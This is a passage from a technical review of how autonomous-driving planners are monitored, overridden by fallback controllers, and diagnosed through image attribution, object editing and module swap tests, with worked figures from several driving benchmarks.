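### The missing cost of needless braking

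Every NeuroNCAP run contains a hazard, and driving on is never the right response, so a device that brakes in the first second of every run would look excellent. Xiong and colleagues say that their braking policy is a proof of concept and that this simulator cannot show the policy's effect on smooth driving.

With the threshold set for 30 false alarms an hour, as in the nuScenes figures, a car that brakes at an alarm and never releases the brake would end its journey after about two minutes on average. A complete test would also run the same monitor at the same threshold on ordinary drives, and report needless stops per hour alongside the collisions prevented.

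Stopping can also cause a crash. Suppose two cars are driving at 25 m/s on a motorway, 20 m apart, and a false alarm makes the front car brake at 6 m/s². If the driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, the rear car needs 25 m more to stop than the front car, so they collide. If the front car instead slows at 2 m/s² and the driver behind brakes at 4 m/s² after the same delay, the gap shrinks by only about 2 m. Xiong and colleagues suggest braking less for less confident alarms, which would first require converting the monitor's scores into reliable probabilities.

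A level crossing, a junction and the path of an oncoming car are also bad places to stop. The fallback therefore needs information about where the car is, and sometimes has to keep it moving.

### Choosing a nearby plan

The mildest response to an alarm is to replace the plan with a similar one. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) generates variants of the path preferred by the planner DiffusionDrive, changing heading and speed by 5% and shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the planner's second and third choices, scores all the candidates against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and follows the safest one. A shift of one metre over four seconds is often enough to keep a car on the road.

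On 12,146 NAVSIM test scenes, the number of plans with a total score of zero fell from 653 to 340. Most of that drop came from fewer plans leaving the drivable area (154, down from 448). But Sural and Rajkumar had also retrained the planner with extra safety losses, and they do not separate the effect of retraining from the effect of choosing among plans. They did not test the method in closed loop. Choosing among similar plans also cannot help if they would all hit the same undetected bus.

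### Argus: take over, drive on, hand back

A stronger response is to hand the car to a second driving program. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the general pattern, Simplex, in which a monitor switches between a capable but untrusted controller and a simple, safe one. The switching rule has to suit the particular system.

In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the end-to-end planners UniAD, VAD and TCP. Their system, Argus, uses a separate network to detect surrounding objects in the camera images and predicts all movements over the next three seconds. To allow for errors, it gradually enlarges the predicted boxes, up to double size for other vehicles. It checks for a collision, a missed stop signal, and a car that has stalled with no reason to wait.

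Argus takes control when four of the last five checks find a collision or stop-signal hazard, so one bad frame does not trigger a takeover. It also takes control when the car has stalled for a whole series of checks. It returns control after 20 clear checks in a row.

During a takeover, Argus searches for a route around fixed obstacles on a grid of one-metre cells. It sets the speed with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another car:

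$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The car's speed is $v$, its desired speed is $v_0$, the gap ahead is $s$ and the closing speed is $\Delta v$. Argus applies the formula to every relevant vehicle, pedestrian, obstacle and stop signal, and drives at the lowest resulting speed.

On the 220 routes of the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, all three planners improved:

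| Planner | Routes completed without a violation | With Argus | Collisions per km | With Argus | Stalls per km | With Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 8.23 | 4.31 | 3.51 | 0.64 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 10.66 | 4.90 | 2.30 | 0.61 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 10.67 | 5.16 | 3.11 | 0.92 |

These gains are large, though several collisions per kilometre remain. The headline 150% improvement in driving score is less informative because it averages a 54% gain on Bench2Drive with a 247% gain on 20 much longer routes. On those longer routes, UniAD's score rose from 0.50 to 2.11 out of 100, and no version completed a route successfully.

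Wang and colleagues count a takeover as necessary if it comes within three seconds before a violation. Argus took over within that window for 94% of violations, and 64% of its takeovers were necessary. Waiting for several bad checks is important for balancing these two rates. On ten routes with UniAD, acting on a single bad check gave a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 1.00. The chosen setting raised precision to 0.67 with the same recall, while requiring all five checks to be bad lowered recall to 0.67. With so few routes, these last figures may depend on only a few events.

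Moving from this test to a real car is harder than it looks, for two reasons. First, UniAD took about 0.53 seconds per plan on the team's hardware, so at that pace four bad checks would take about two seconds and 20 clear ones more than ten. Second, the formula uses $s_0=4$ m, $T=0.25$ s, $a=11$ m/s² and $b=20$ m/s², a braking rate about twice what ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. At 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, these values give a desired gap $s^*$ of only 9.9 m. With $T=1.5$ s, $a=2$ m/s² and $b=3$ m/s², the gap would be 39 m, so a version for the road would have to react much earlier.

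### AutoAgent0: verify, re-plan, then brake

*AutoAgent0* (2026), published in October, describes a system that checks each plan before the car drives it and looks for another manoeuvre if the check fails. A separate detector with cameras, lidar and radar supplies the list of objects. The check is a variant of the NAVSIM score. A predicted collision, an endpoint off the road or a short time to collision with a pedestrian sets the score to zero. Otherwise it is NAVSIM's weighted average of time to collision (TTC) and progress (EP), with lane keeping (LK) in place of comfort:

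$$\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{LK}}{12}$$

An endpoint on the hard shoulder halves the result. The system rejects plans below 0.43, because a plan that gets zero on any two of the formula's three terms can reach at most 5/12, or 0.417.

If the planner has no acceptable candidate, a vision-language model (Claude Opus 5 in the main tests) receives front-camera images and the reason for the rejection. It picks one of 15 manoeuvres, including waiting, creeping forward, reversing, changing lanes and passing an obstacle. A conventional program generates paths for that manoeuvre, and the same check accepts or rejects them. The model can try up to three times, and each time it receives the reason for the last rejection. If no path passes the check, the car brakes.

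The main benchmark, Fail2Drive, pairs 100 ordinary simulated routes with versions that contain unusual events. Averaged over both kinds of route, the success rate rose from 32.0% to 69.0% for UniAD, from 63.4% to 83.4% for SparseDriveV2 and from 85.0% to 90.3% for BridgeDrive. Part of the gain for the camera-only planners may come from the extra sensors and from detector modules trained on images from the same simulator.

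Adding the parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2 shows what braking alone achieves:

| Version | Success | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the check, braking if it fails | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better object detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

With the check and braking alone, collisions fell by nearly four fifths, yet the car completed fewer routes because it often stayed where it had stopped. The recovery manoeuvres got it moving again at the price of more collisions. A stricter threshold has the opposite effect, as a test on 34 routes showed:

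| Threshold | Success | Collisions per route | Routes that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.6% | 0.176 | 4 |
| 0.43 | 88.2% | 0.059 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 76.5% | 0.029 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 64.7% | 0.000 | 12 |

At a threshold of 0.84, the car had no collisions but failed to finish more than a third of the routes in time, a drawback that NeuroNCAP cannot measure. The exact optimum is less certain. A threshold of 0.45 gave 82.4% success and 0.147 collisions per route, but with 34 routes, two failures are enough to account for the difference in success.

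SparseDriveV2 alone succeeded on 63.8% of 160 routes. Its success rate was 55.6% when it braked under the safe-distance rules of RSS, 46.3% with an uncertainty monitor and 83.8% with AutoAgent0. The comparison is biased towards AutoAgent0, because the other systems could replace a plan only if their alternative scored higher on AutoAgent0's check. In one run, the RSS rules required braking as animals crossed the road, but the car kept driving because the original plan scored higher.

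The most serious limitation is the language model's response time. A request to Claude Opus 5 took a median of 4.7 seconds, and the simulator paused while the system waited for recovery decisions. A car at 10 m/s would travel 47 m in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results do not show that the system can protect a car during such a delay. On a road, a faster safety system would have to slow or stop the car first, and the language model could then help it start moving again.

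### Giving control back

Handing control back too early can make the car switch back and forth. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.50 and the risk score wavers between 0.48 and 0.52. A car that returns control whenever the score drops below 0.50 would brake and release several times within a few seconds. Returning control only when the score drops below a lower threshold, such as 0.30, prevents this.

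*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives a precise version for controllers in general. A function $V(x)$ measures how far the system's state $x$ is from the point to which the safe controller steers it, and $c$ marks the edge of the region from which that controller can recover. The main controller takes over again only when

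$$V(x)\le\alpha c$$

With $\alpha$ below 1, the state has to be well inside the region.

A simpler safeguard is to keep the fallback in control for a minimum time. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the fallback keeps control for a set number of steps, drives 40% more slowly and does not change lanes. But the two conditions for switching to it never occurred in the benchmark, so the supervisor's entire effect came from limits on steering and throttle that applied during normal driving. A better driving score alone does not prove that the fallback worked, so teams should also log every takeover.

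The planner may also fail again soon after it regains control, because the situation that caused the first failure may still be there. AutoAgent0 lets the planner resume once the recovery manoeuvre has finished and a new plan from the planner passes the check, but only 67.4% of recoveries led to five seconds of trouble-free driving. A car that returns control to the planner therefore needs a limit on how often it does so, and somewhere safe to stop if the planner fails again.

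## Tracing an unsafe plan to cameras and image regions

Braking or choosing another path deals with one dangerous plan but doesn't change the planner, which can make the same mistake at the next junction. To correct the planner, an engineer has to find out what led to the plan. The engineer can start by changing the camera images and measuring how much the plan changes.

### Scoring a region of the image

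Attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to an output. Yang and colleagues, whose collision label appeared earlier, developed an attribution method for planners with six cameras. They divide each image into small patches of similar colour, which tend to follow the outlines of objects, and pool the patches from all six cameras. Two tests measure how much the plan depends on any set of patches $S$.

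The sufficiency test keeps only the patches in $S$, replaces everything else with a fixed value and runs the planner again. The necessity test does the opposite, removing $S$ and keeping the rest:

$$F_{\text{suf}}(S)=-\lVert \hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert_2,\qquad F_{\text{nec}}(S)=\lVert \hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert_2$$

Here $\hat y$ is the original plan, $V$ is the set of all patches, and the double bars measure the distance between two plans. The final score adds the two results, with weights $a$ and $b$:

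$$F(S)=a\,F_{\text{suf}}(S)+b\,F_{\text{nec}}(S)$$

Suppose both weights are 1 and $S$ covers a van stopped ahead. When the planner sees only the van, its plan is 0.4 m from the original, and when only the van is hidden, the plan moves by 2.1 m. The score is −0.4 + 2.1 = 1.7. If $S$ instead covers a patch of sky, and the plan moves by 3.0 m when only that patch is visible and by 0.1 m when only it is hidden, the score is −3.0 + 0.1 = −2.9.

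Either test alone can mislead. If the left and right lane lines both show where the lane goes, removing one may leave the plan unchanged, so both would look unimportant on the necessity test. Removing a large bright patch may also disturb the network and shift the plan even though the patch contains little useful information, which its low sufficiency score would reveal.

### Searching from coarse to fine

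Testing every set of patches is impossible, since even 60 patches form more than a billion billion sets. A greedy search starts with the patch that scores best, then repeatedly adds whichever patch raises the set's score most. Each patch's attribution is how much it raised the score when it was added. If a set scores 1.7 and adding a patch brings it to 2.0, that patch's attribution is 0.3.

A patch's attribution therefore depends on which patches the search has already chosen. If the set already contains one headlight of an approaching car, the other headlight may add almost nothing, although it looks the same.

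A complete greedy search is still slow because every score requires two runs of the planner. Yang and colleagues shorten it in three steps:

1. Merge neighbouring patches into groups.
2. Rank the groups from all six cameras with a greedy search.
3. Rank the patches inside each group, keeping all higher-ranked groups in the set.

For 60 patches, a complete search scores 60 sets to find the first patch, 59 to find the second, and so on, for a total of 1,830. If the patches are split into ten groups of six, ranking the groups takes 55 scores and ranking the patches within each group takes another 21, for a total of 265.

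To check the rankings, the team revealed the patches in ranked order and measured how quickly the original plan returned. On UniAD, a complete greedy search scored 0.876 and the coarse-to-fine search scored 0.776, while RISE, an older method that averages over random masks, scored 0.735. The coarse-to-fine search took a fifth as long as the complete search.

### Reducing a map to three numbers

An engineer can't look at the attribution maps of thousands of plans, so Yang and colleagues summarise each map in three statistics. Let $p(c,u,v)$ be the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, at pixel $(u,v)$ of camera $c$, and let $m_c$ be the total share for that camera.

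Entropy measures how widely the attribution spreads over all the pixels:

$$H=-\sum_{c,u,v}p(c,u,v)\log p(c,u,v)$$

If 1,000 pixels share it equally, $H$ is 6.9, and if a million do, it is 13.8.

The second statistic measures the spread within a camera. It is the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre in each image, giving more weight to cameras with more attribution. Two equally important points 400 pixels apart give 40,000, while two points 20 pixels apart give 100.

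The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the $C$ cameras share the attribution:

$$\text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{c'}|m_c-m_{c'}|}{2C\sum_c m_c}$$

It is 0 if all six cameras contribute equally, 0.67 if two share everything equally and 0.83 if one has all the weight.

Yang and colleagues expect low entropy, a small spread and a high Gini coefficient to accompany failures, because a plan that depends on a small area could change if dirt or another vehicle covered that area. This heuristic has obvious exceptions. For example, a car behind a braking lorry should base its plan mainly on the lorry.

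### Do the statistics predict collisions?

The team computed the statistics on nuScenes validation frames for three end-to-end planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. A logistic regression then predicted from these statistics whether each plan would overlap an obstacle. The table gives the AUROC.

| Inputs | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.721 | 0.691 | 0.606 |
| Spread within a camera | 0.615 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
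| Gini coefficient across cameras | 0.647 | 0.628 | 0.602 |
| All three statistics | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Scene layout | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| Scene layout and all three statistics | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.795 |

When the team fitted the regression on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest, the three statistics still reached 0.76 to 0.78. Maps made with RISE reached only 0.64 to 0.73. The most useful statistic differs between planners, so each planner would need its own regression.

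The layout controls are the number of visible objects, their spread within each image and their distribution across the cameras. These controls have an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.64, which suggests that the statistics reflect more than how busy the street is.

A second set of ten controls, including the car's speed and the number of approaching road users, is harder to interpret. On GenAD, all ten together reached 0.477, while speed alone reached 0.648. Adding nine inputs should not make a regression that much worse on the data used to fit it. There was probably an error in the fit or in the handling of missing values, so the comparison may understate how predictive these controls are.

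Speed also predicts UniAD's path error better than the three attribution statistics do. Its rank correlation with average displacement error was 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the statistics. Combining the statistics with the ten controls raised the correlation to 0.48, so the maps contain some information that speed does not.

Yang and colleagues left the plan's length and curvature out of the controls because these are closely related to the outcome. This makes sense for testing whether scene layout explains the result, but a monitor already has the plan. In the audit of VAD described earlier, the plan, the ego state and the command together predicted most kinds of failure better than internal features did. The attribution study doesn't include this comparison. Even the overlap rule did about as well on UniAD and GenAD, though under a label that also counts passing within a metre.

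The method is also far too slow to use in a moving car. One frame took about 1,270 seconds (21 minutes) for UniAD, 268 seconds for BridgeAD and 174 seconds for GenAD. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out live monitoring, and they warn against treating an AUROC of 0.77 as evidence that a planner is safe to deploy. But an engineer investigating a crash can wait 21 minutes per frame, and the map itself is more useful to them than the three numbers.

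Gradient methods need much less computation. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up how strongly each pixel affects the output as the image changes in steps from blank to real. *TuringPAI* (2026) used it to compare two versions of a planner with seven cameras. In one scene, the second version's map highlighted a vulnerable road user at the front left more clearly than the first version's map did. *TuringPAI* describes this only as a possible sign that the second version used an additional cue, and a visual comparison of a few maps can't support a stronger conclusion.

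### Removing a camera or the speed signal

A coarser test removes a whole camera. Motzkus and Bernhard did this with iPad, the planner that refines a small set of proposed paths. They extracted features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a planner's internal numbers as a few active concepts. Removing the rear camera did not change these features. The prediction also had no measurable gradient with respect to the rear image, so small changes to its pixels had no detectable effect on the output.

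They conclude that the training data gave iPad no reason to use the rear view, and suspect the same is true of other planners trained on NAVSIM. Developers could leave the camera out or change the training so that the planner has to use it. They should first check that the rear image reaches the network, since a faulty connection would produce the same result. Whichever the cause, a plan to brake hard would not account for a car close behind that only the rear camera can see.

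The same kind of test can compare the cameras with other inputs. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ran the planner Alpamayo 1.5 on 120 recorded clips and removed one input at a time. Removing the car's recent motion changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about twelve in another 120 clips, chosen for unusual events such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic. The cameras' relative influence was much greater for sideways movement.

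A planner must depend on the motion data to some extent, so the ratio alone does not prove a fault. Other planners can show the opposite pattern. *PixelPilot* (2026) reports a lower path error for its planner with images alone (0.71) than with ego state alone (0.90), while two earlier planners, OmniDrive and Impromptu-VLA, did much better with ego state alone.

### Changing one object in a realistic image

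In the sufficiency test, a planner trained on complete street views receives six masked, mostly blank images. Its plan may change because these images are unlike any real scene, rather than because they lack a particular piece of information. *What Do They See?* (2026) therefore recommends erasing an object and filling the gap with plausible background, which keeps the rest of the scene the same and the image similar to the training data.

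Image editing can also add objects or change their appearance. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a planner with one front camera that generates 50 candidate paths and chooses one. Their editing process has four steps:

1. A detector lists the objects in the image.
2. A vision-language model proposes one suitable change, such as adding a pedestrian where there is a crosswalk.
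3. A program accepts only changes from a fixed list.
4. An image editor makes the change, and the planner runs again with the same past motion and route instruction.

This process produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. In 193 of them a green light was changed to red, in 145 a pedestrian was added, and in 46 a stop sign was added. In one example, changing the light from green to red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. Because only the image changed, these examples show that the camera view can change the plan, which a heat map over a single unedited image cannot show.

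The edits sometimes failed. In one image, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the street and deleted parked cars. In another, it added a pedestrian on a pavement so far from the car's path that the car didn't need to react. In a third, it added a clear stop sign, but the planner barely shortened its path. An engineer has to look at each edited image to determine whether the planner ignores stop signs or the editor drew a bad one.

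Removing an object convincingly also means removing its traces. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate the results of three removal tools. ObjectClear averaged 4.61 out of 5, while the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The team attributes ObjectClear's higher score to its ability to remove shadows, reflections and glare along with the object. They discarded images in which such traces remained, for example the red glow of a removed vehicle's tail lights.

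Another check measures the effect of the editing itself. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, erased pedestrians from real driving images. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original but in only 8.5% of the edited images. Pasting similar patches of artificial background onto empty road moved the plans by 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did, so most of the measured effect came from the pedestrian's absence.

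A simulator avoids these artefacts because it can render the scene without an object. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes each object in turn in the CARLA simulator, measures how the driving changes, and judges attention maps against the result. However, simulated streets may not look like the ones where a planner will drive.

### How much the image contributes

Individual edits show that the image can matter, but not how much it matters overall. Gagvani and colleagues estimated its overall influence on their planner's internal features, which they again extracted with a sparse autoencoder. They combined each of 9,000 images with three route instructions (left, right and straight on) and two motion histories, one for a stationary car and the other for a car driving steadily at 5.96 m/s. This gave 54,000 sets of features. They then used analysis of variance, a standard statistical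 method, to divide the variation in these features among the image, the instruction, the motion history and their combinations.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route instruction | 26.1% |
| Motion history | 24.0% |
| Instruction combined with history | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image combined with instruction | 7.2% |
| Image combined with history | 6.9% |
| All three combined | 4.4% |

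The image alone explains 14.3% of the variance, and its combinations with the other inputs explain another 18.5%. As an example of a combination, suppose a feature is 1 when the light is red and the car is moving, and 0 otherwise. If half the images show a red light and half the histories show a moving car, the image alone explains a third of the variance, the history alone another third, and their combination the rest. The 14.3% therefore understates the image's influence, and a better figure is 32.8%, which includes the combinations.

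Even so, two thirds of the variation does not depend on what the camera recorded. This is partly because of the planner's design. The vector that Gagvani and colleagues analysed starts as a summary of the motion history and the instruction, then collects information from the image. The test inputs also matter. If the two histories had been 5 and 6 m/s instead of a standstill and 5.96 m/s, motion history would probably have accounted for less of the variation and the image for more.

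The percentages also describe features, not plans. A feature that varies little over 9,000 images may still make the car stop at a red light, and a large variation may come from the weather or building style. To find out how much the camera affects the path, an engineer should repeat the analysis on the waypoints.

### When the bright spot is in the wrong place

Some causes have no location in the image. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that a feature may respond to lighting, weather or the composition of the whole scene, none of which a heat map can show clearly. A feature can also respond to everything except a particular object, or depend mainly on the ego state. In these cases, the map still highlights some part of the image, and an engineer may mistake that part for the cause.

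The network's structure can also produce bright spots. Motzkus and Bernhard found high attribution in the centre of the image in maps for the planner GTRS, which they trace to how the planner's image-processing layers pass signals backwards. This artefact looks like a sensible result because the road ahead is usually in the centre. Running the same method on an image with nothing relevant in the centre would help expose it.

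Attribution is also harder for planners that score candidate paths. GTRS predicts a separate score for obeying traffic lights, which is highest when there is no violation, including when there is no traffic light. Attribution methods work best when an output rises because the network has detected something, so they may have nothing to highlight for this score. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest training planners to predict violations instead, so that a high output corresponds to visible evidence.

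### The pedestrian who gets no weight

An accurate attribution map can still omit the cause of a crash. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crosswalk and the planner keeps the car at 8 m/s. If the plan is the same with and without the pedestrian in the image, the pedestrian's necessity is zero. The highest-scoring patches will be those that support continuing to drive, such as the lane lines and the clear road beyond the crosswalk.

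The map for the same street without a pedestrian could look almost identical, even though the plan would be safe there. The formulas above compare plans only with each other. They contain no term for the distance between the car and the pedestrian, so they can explain why the planner chose this path but not why it is dangerous.

This problem seems to be common. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested six planners on 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. Because the car was stationary in most of the recordings, they also ran every scene with input speeds of 4 and 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian in the image came within a metre of the pedestrian's recorded path. With the pedestrian visible, the plan both moved and gained clearance by at least half a metre in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

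The artificial speeds do not match the recorded scenes, which could have affected the plans. But the result was much the same at the recorded speeds alone, with one successful avoidance in 53 cases. Darkening the image to resemble night usually changed the plan more than removing the pedestrian did. Removing the pedestrian had the larger effect in only 4% to 23% of scenes, depending on the planner.

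To find an object the planner ignored, an engineer needs a list of hazards from another source, such as human annotations or a separate detector. They can then erase each hazard in turn and measure how far the plan moves and how much its clearance changes. If a pedestrian stands in the car's path and erasing them does not change the plan, they are a strong candidate for the cause, even though an attribution ranking would put them last.

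Erasing the pedestrian does not show why the planner failed to react. Cercola and colleagues distinguish three possibilities: the internal features may contain no trace of the hazard, they may contain it but influence the plan too little, or the planner may be unable to produce a suitable braking path. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of the paths Alpamayo 1.5 generated hit the obstacle. Yet using the model's internal visual features, a simple classifier could tell almost without error whether the obstacle was there. Changing only the images cannot distinguish this failure from one in which the features contain no trace of the obstacle, so the next measurements have to come from inside the network.

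## Tracing an unsafe plan to a component of the model

Erasing a pedestrian from an image can show that the plan does not depend on the pedestrian, but the fault could be anywhere between the camera and the waypoints. Planners such as UniAD and VAD output detected agents and a predicted path for each, so an engineer can check these outputs before examining the rest of the network.

### Missed, mispredicted or ignored

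Xiong and colleagues distinguish three causes of a collision in a planner like UniAD. The planner may fail to detect the agent, detect it but predict the wrong path, or get both right and still plan a collision. An engineer can tell these apart in four steps:

1. Find the road user that the plan hits first, using the recorded positions.
2. Look for a matching detection.
3. Compare the agent's predicted path with the path it took.
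4. If both outputs are right, remove the agent from the planner's internal features and check whether the plan changes.

Xiong and colleagues took the first two steps for the collisions on nuScenes. The four planners had detected the agent they hit in 71% to 85% of their collisions. These shares depend on the matching rule. The released version of GenAD labels trucks and buses as cars, and Xiong and colleagues counted these as correct detections. If they had required the right class, GenAD's share of undetected agents would have risen from under a fifth to 32.4%.

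They did not separate wrong predictions from bad planning, but the overlap rule described earlier gives a rough idea. If the plan overlaps the planner's own predicted box for an agent, the planning stage failed to avoid a conflict it could have detected from that prediction. If the plan clears the predicted box but hits the real agent, the detected position or the predicted path was wrong. The rule flagged about half of the collisions, so planning may be at fault in roughly that share. This estimate is loose because the rule adds a one-metre margin and the plan may overlap one agent's box but hit a different agent.

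Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, sorted simulated crashes in NeuroNCAP by whether the planner had detected the other vehicle. It had done so in 95.9% of the crashes for the planner DiffusionDrive and 95.8% for SparseDrive. They call all of these planning failures. The figure for DiffusionDrive looks less striking next to the runs that did not end in a crash:

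| DiffusionDrive | Crash | No crash |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detected | 27.8% of runs | 65.3% |
| Vehicle missed | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive detected the vehicle in 93% of all runs, so it would have detected the vehicle in close to 93% of crashes even if detection had no effect on crashing. It crashed less often when it missed the vehicle (17%) than when it detected it (30%), because most of the missed vehicles were stationary ones that DiffusionDrive avoided anyway.

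These results are good evidence that missed vehicles are not the main problem in this test. The evidence that planning is the main problem is weaker, because a vehicle counts as detected if the planner found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 m, and the classification has no category for a wrong forecast.

Detections can also score well on the usual metrics and still cause a crash. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for object lists that scored very highly on perception metrics but made a planner fail. They found such lists for two planners in the CARLA simulator. These lists were isolated among the planners' possible inputs, which suggests that random errors of the same size would rarely have the same effect.

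### Removing one agent's token

The fourth step tests whether the plan depends on a particular agent. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, did this with SparseDrive, which passes 50 agent tokens to its planning stage. They set one token to zero, reran only the planning stage and measured the change:

$$r_i=\lVert f(Q,e)-f_{\setminus i}(Q,e)\rVert_2$$

Here $Q$ is the set of tokens, $e$ is the ego state, and $f_{\setminus i}$ is the plan without agent $i$. If the model correctly detects a cyclist and predicts their motion, but the cyclist's $r_i$ is near zero and the plan hits them, the fault is probably in the planning stage.

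Guo and colleagues decided which agents should affect the plan by computing a relevance score from each agent's position, speed, class and detection confidence. An agent scores high if it is in the car's path or on course to hit the car soon. In 81 nuScenes frames, removing a relevant agent changed the plan by 4.6% on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%, a ratio of about 9.5.

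The most influential irrelevant agent in each frame, however, changed the plan by 4.8% on average, as much as a typical relevant agent. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the planner sometimes relies on things that cannot affect the car. Their comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem because it uses the largest of roughly 40 values per frame for irrelevant agents but an average for relevant ones. The relevance score also comes from SparseDrive's own detections, so the test cannot reveal when the planner ignores a pedestrian that SparseDrive failed to detect.

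### Replacing a module and rerunning the planner

A module's output can be wrong without causing the bad plan. In a swap test, the engineer replaces one module's output with the correct values, reruns everything after it and checks whether the plan becomes safe. This is straightforward in a modular stack, where modules exchange lists of objects and paths that people can correct. UniAD's planning stage instead uses tokens and bird's-eye-view features, which are vectors of 256 numbers whose correct values nobody can write down.

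In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) avoided this problem by keeping UniAD's perception and replacing its planner with 16 textbook planners. These follow hand-written rules and use UniAD's decoded outputs, such as agents with predicted paths and the drivable area. The best one first uses a search method called hybrid A\* to find a drivable path around stationary obstacles. An optimiser then adjusts speed and steering over three seconds and checks each moment of the plan against the predicted positions of other agents.

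Each planner drove 436 scenarios in the HUGSIM simulator, most of them with an added car in a dangerous position. HUGSIM scores each drive from 0 to 100 by multiplying the share of the route completed by a safety and comfort score. UniAD's own planner averaged 32.0 and the best textbook planner 41.8. The table shows where the difference arose, with standard errors in brackets.

| Added car | Gain | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner |
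|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 18.8 (4.2) | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | 17.8 (4.1) | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | 15.1 (8.0) | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Same direction | 10.8 (3.4) | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| None | 8.1 (3.0) | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steering at the ego vehicle | −1.0 (2.8) | 12.9 | 13.9 |

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In those runs, the textbook planner completed the route 31 times, hit a car 131 times, and neither finished nor hit a car 20 times. Look attributes UniAD's crashes in the 31 completed runs to its planner, because UniAD's perception was good enough for the textbook planner to drive safely.

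That conclusion is convincing for stationary cars, which UniAD's planner hit in 39% of scenarios and the textbook planner in 16%. It is less certain for moving cars, because once the two planners take different paths, the cameras record different images, and UniAD may detect a car in one run and miss it in the other. A small difference in timing can also decide whether two cars collide. But caution alone does not explain the gain, because the gain was largest (14.6 points) where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed.

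The number of crashes attributed to the planner also depends on which planner replaces it. Seven of the 16 textbook planners scored worse than UniAD's own, and a test with one of those would probably have attributed fewer crashes to UniAD's planner.

The 131 runs in which both planners hit a car remain unexplained. The planners could have acted on the same perception error, or each could have made its own mistake. Look suggests rerunning the test with the simulator's true bounding boxes. If the textbook planner then completed the route, errors in UniAD's detections or forecasts would have been part of the cause of its collisions.

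Module ablations measure the average effect of removing a component. Hu and colleagues, for example, found a lower collision rate when they trained UniAD on all its tasks. This shows that the tasks help overall, but it can't be used to identify which one failed at a particular junction.

A swap test that uses only open-loop scores could miss a serious perception fault. Li and colleagues found that removing the cameras barely affected VAD's open-loop scores if the network received the ego state. It is better to measure clearance from other road users or to run the planner in closed loop.

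An engineer can also run the test in reverse by adding mistakes to a correct object list. *EMPERROR* (2024) presents a model that generates realistic detection errors and uses it to provoke collisions in a planner trained by imitation. The model works on bounding boxes, and the paper leaves extending it to the internal features of end-to-end planners for later work.

### Dividing the blame between two modules

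Even a perfect swap test may not identify a single culprit. Suppose a plan overlaps a cyclist by 0.2 m, which counts as a clearance of −0.2 m. The engineer can correct perception, planning or both, and gets these results:

| Corrected | Clearance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.2 m |
| Perception | 0.3 m |
| Planning | 0.4 m |
| Both | 1.5 m |

Correcting perception first adds 0.5 m. Correcting it after planning adds 1.1 m, because a better planner makes better use of the correct position. Similarly, correcting planning adds 0.6 m if done first and 1.2 m if done second. If the engineer tests only one order, the module corrected second will therefore appear to be the main cause.

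The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over all orders:

$$\phi_{\text{perception}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.3+0.2)+(1.5-0.4)\big]=0.8$$

$$\phi_{\text{planning}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.4+0.2)+(1.5-0.3)\big]=0.9$$

The two values add up to 1.7 m, the full improvement from −0.2 to 1.5 m. The method needs a run for every combination of corrected and uncorrected modules, so two modules need four runs and UniAD's five main modules need 32.

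The Shapley values divide the gain fairly between the two modules, but they don't show which one to repair. Correcting either module alone prevents the contact, but if the car must keep 1 m from cyclists, the team has to correct both. The Shapley values are the same under either requirement.

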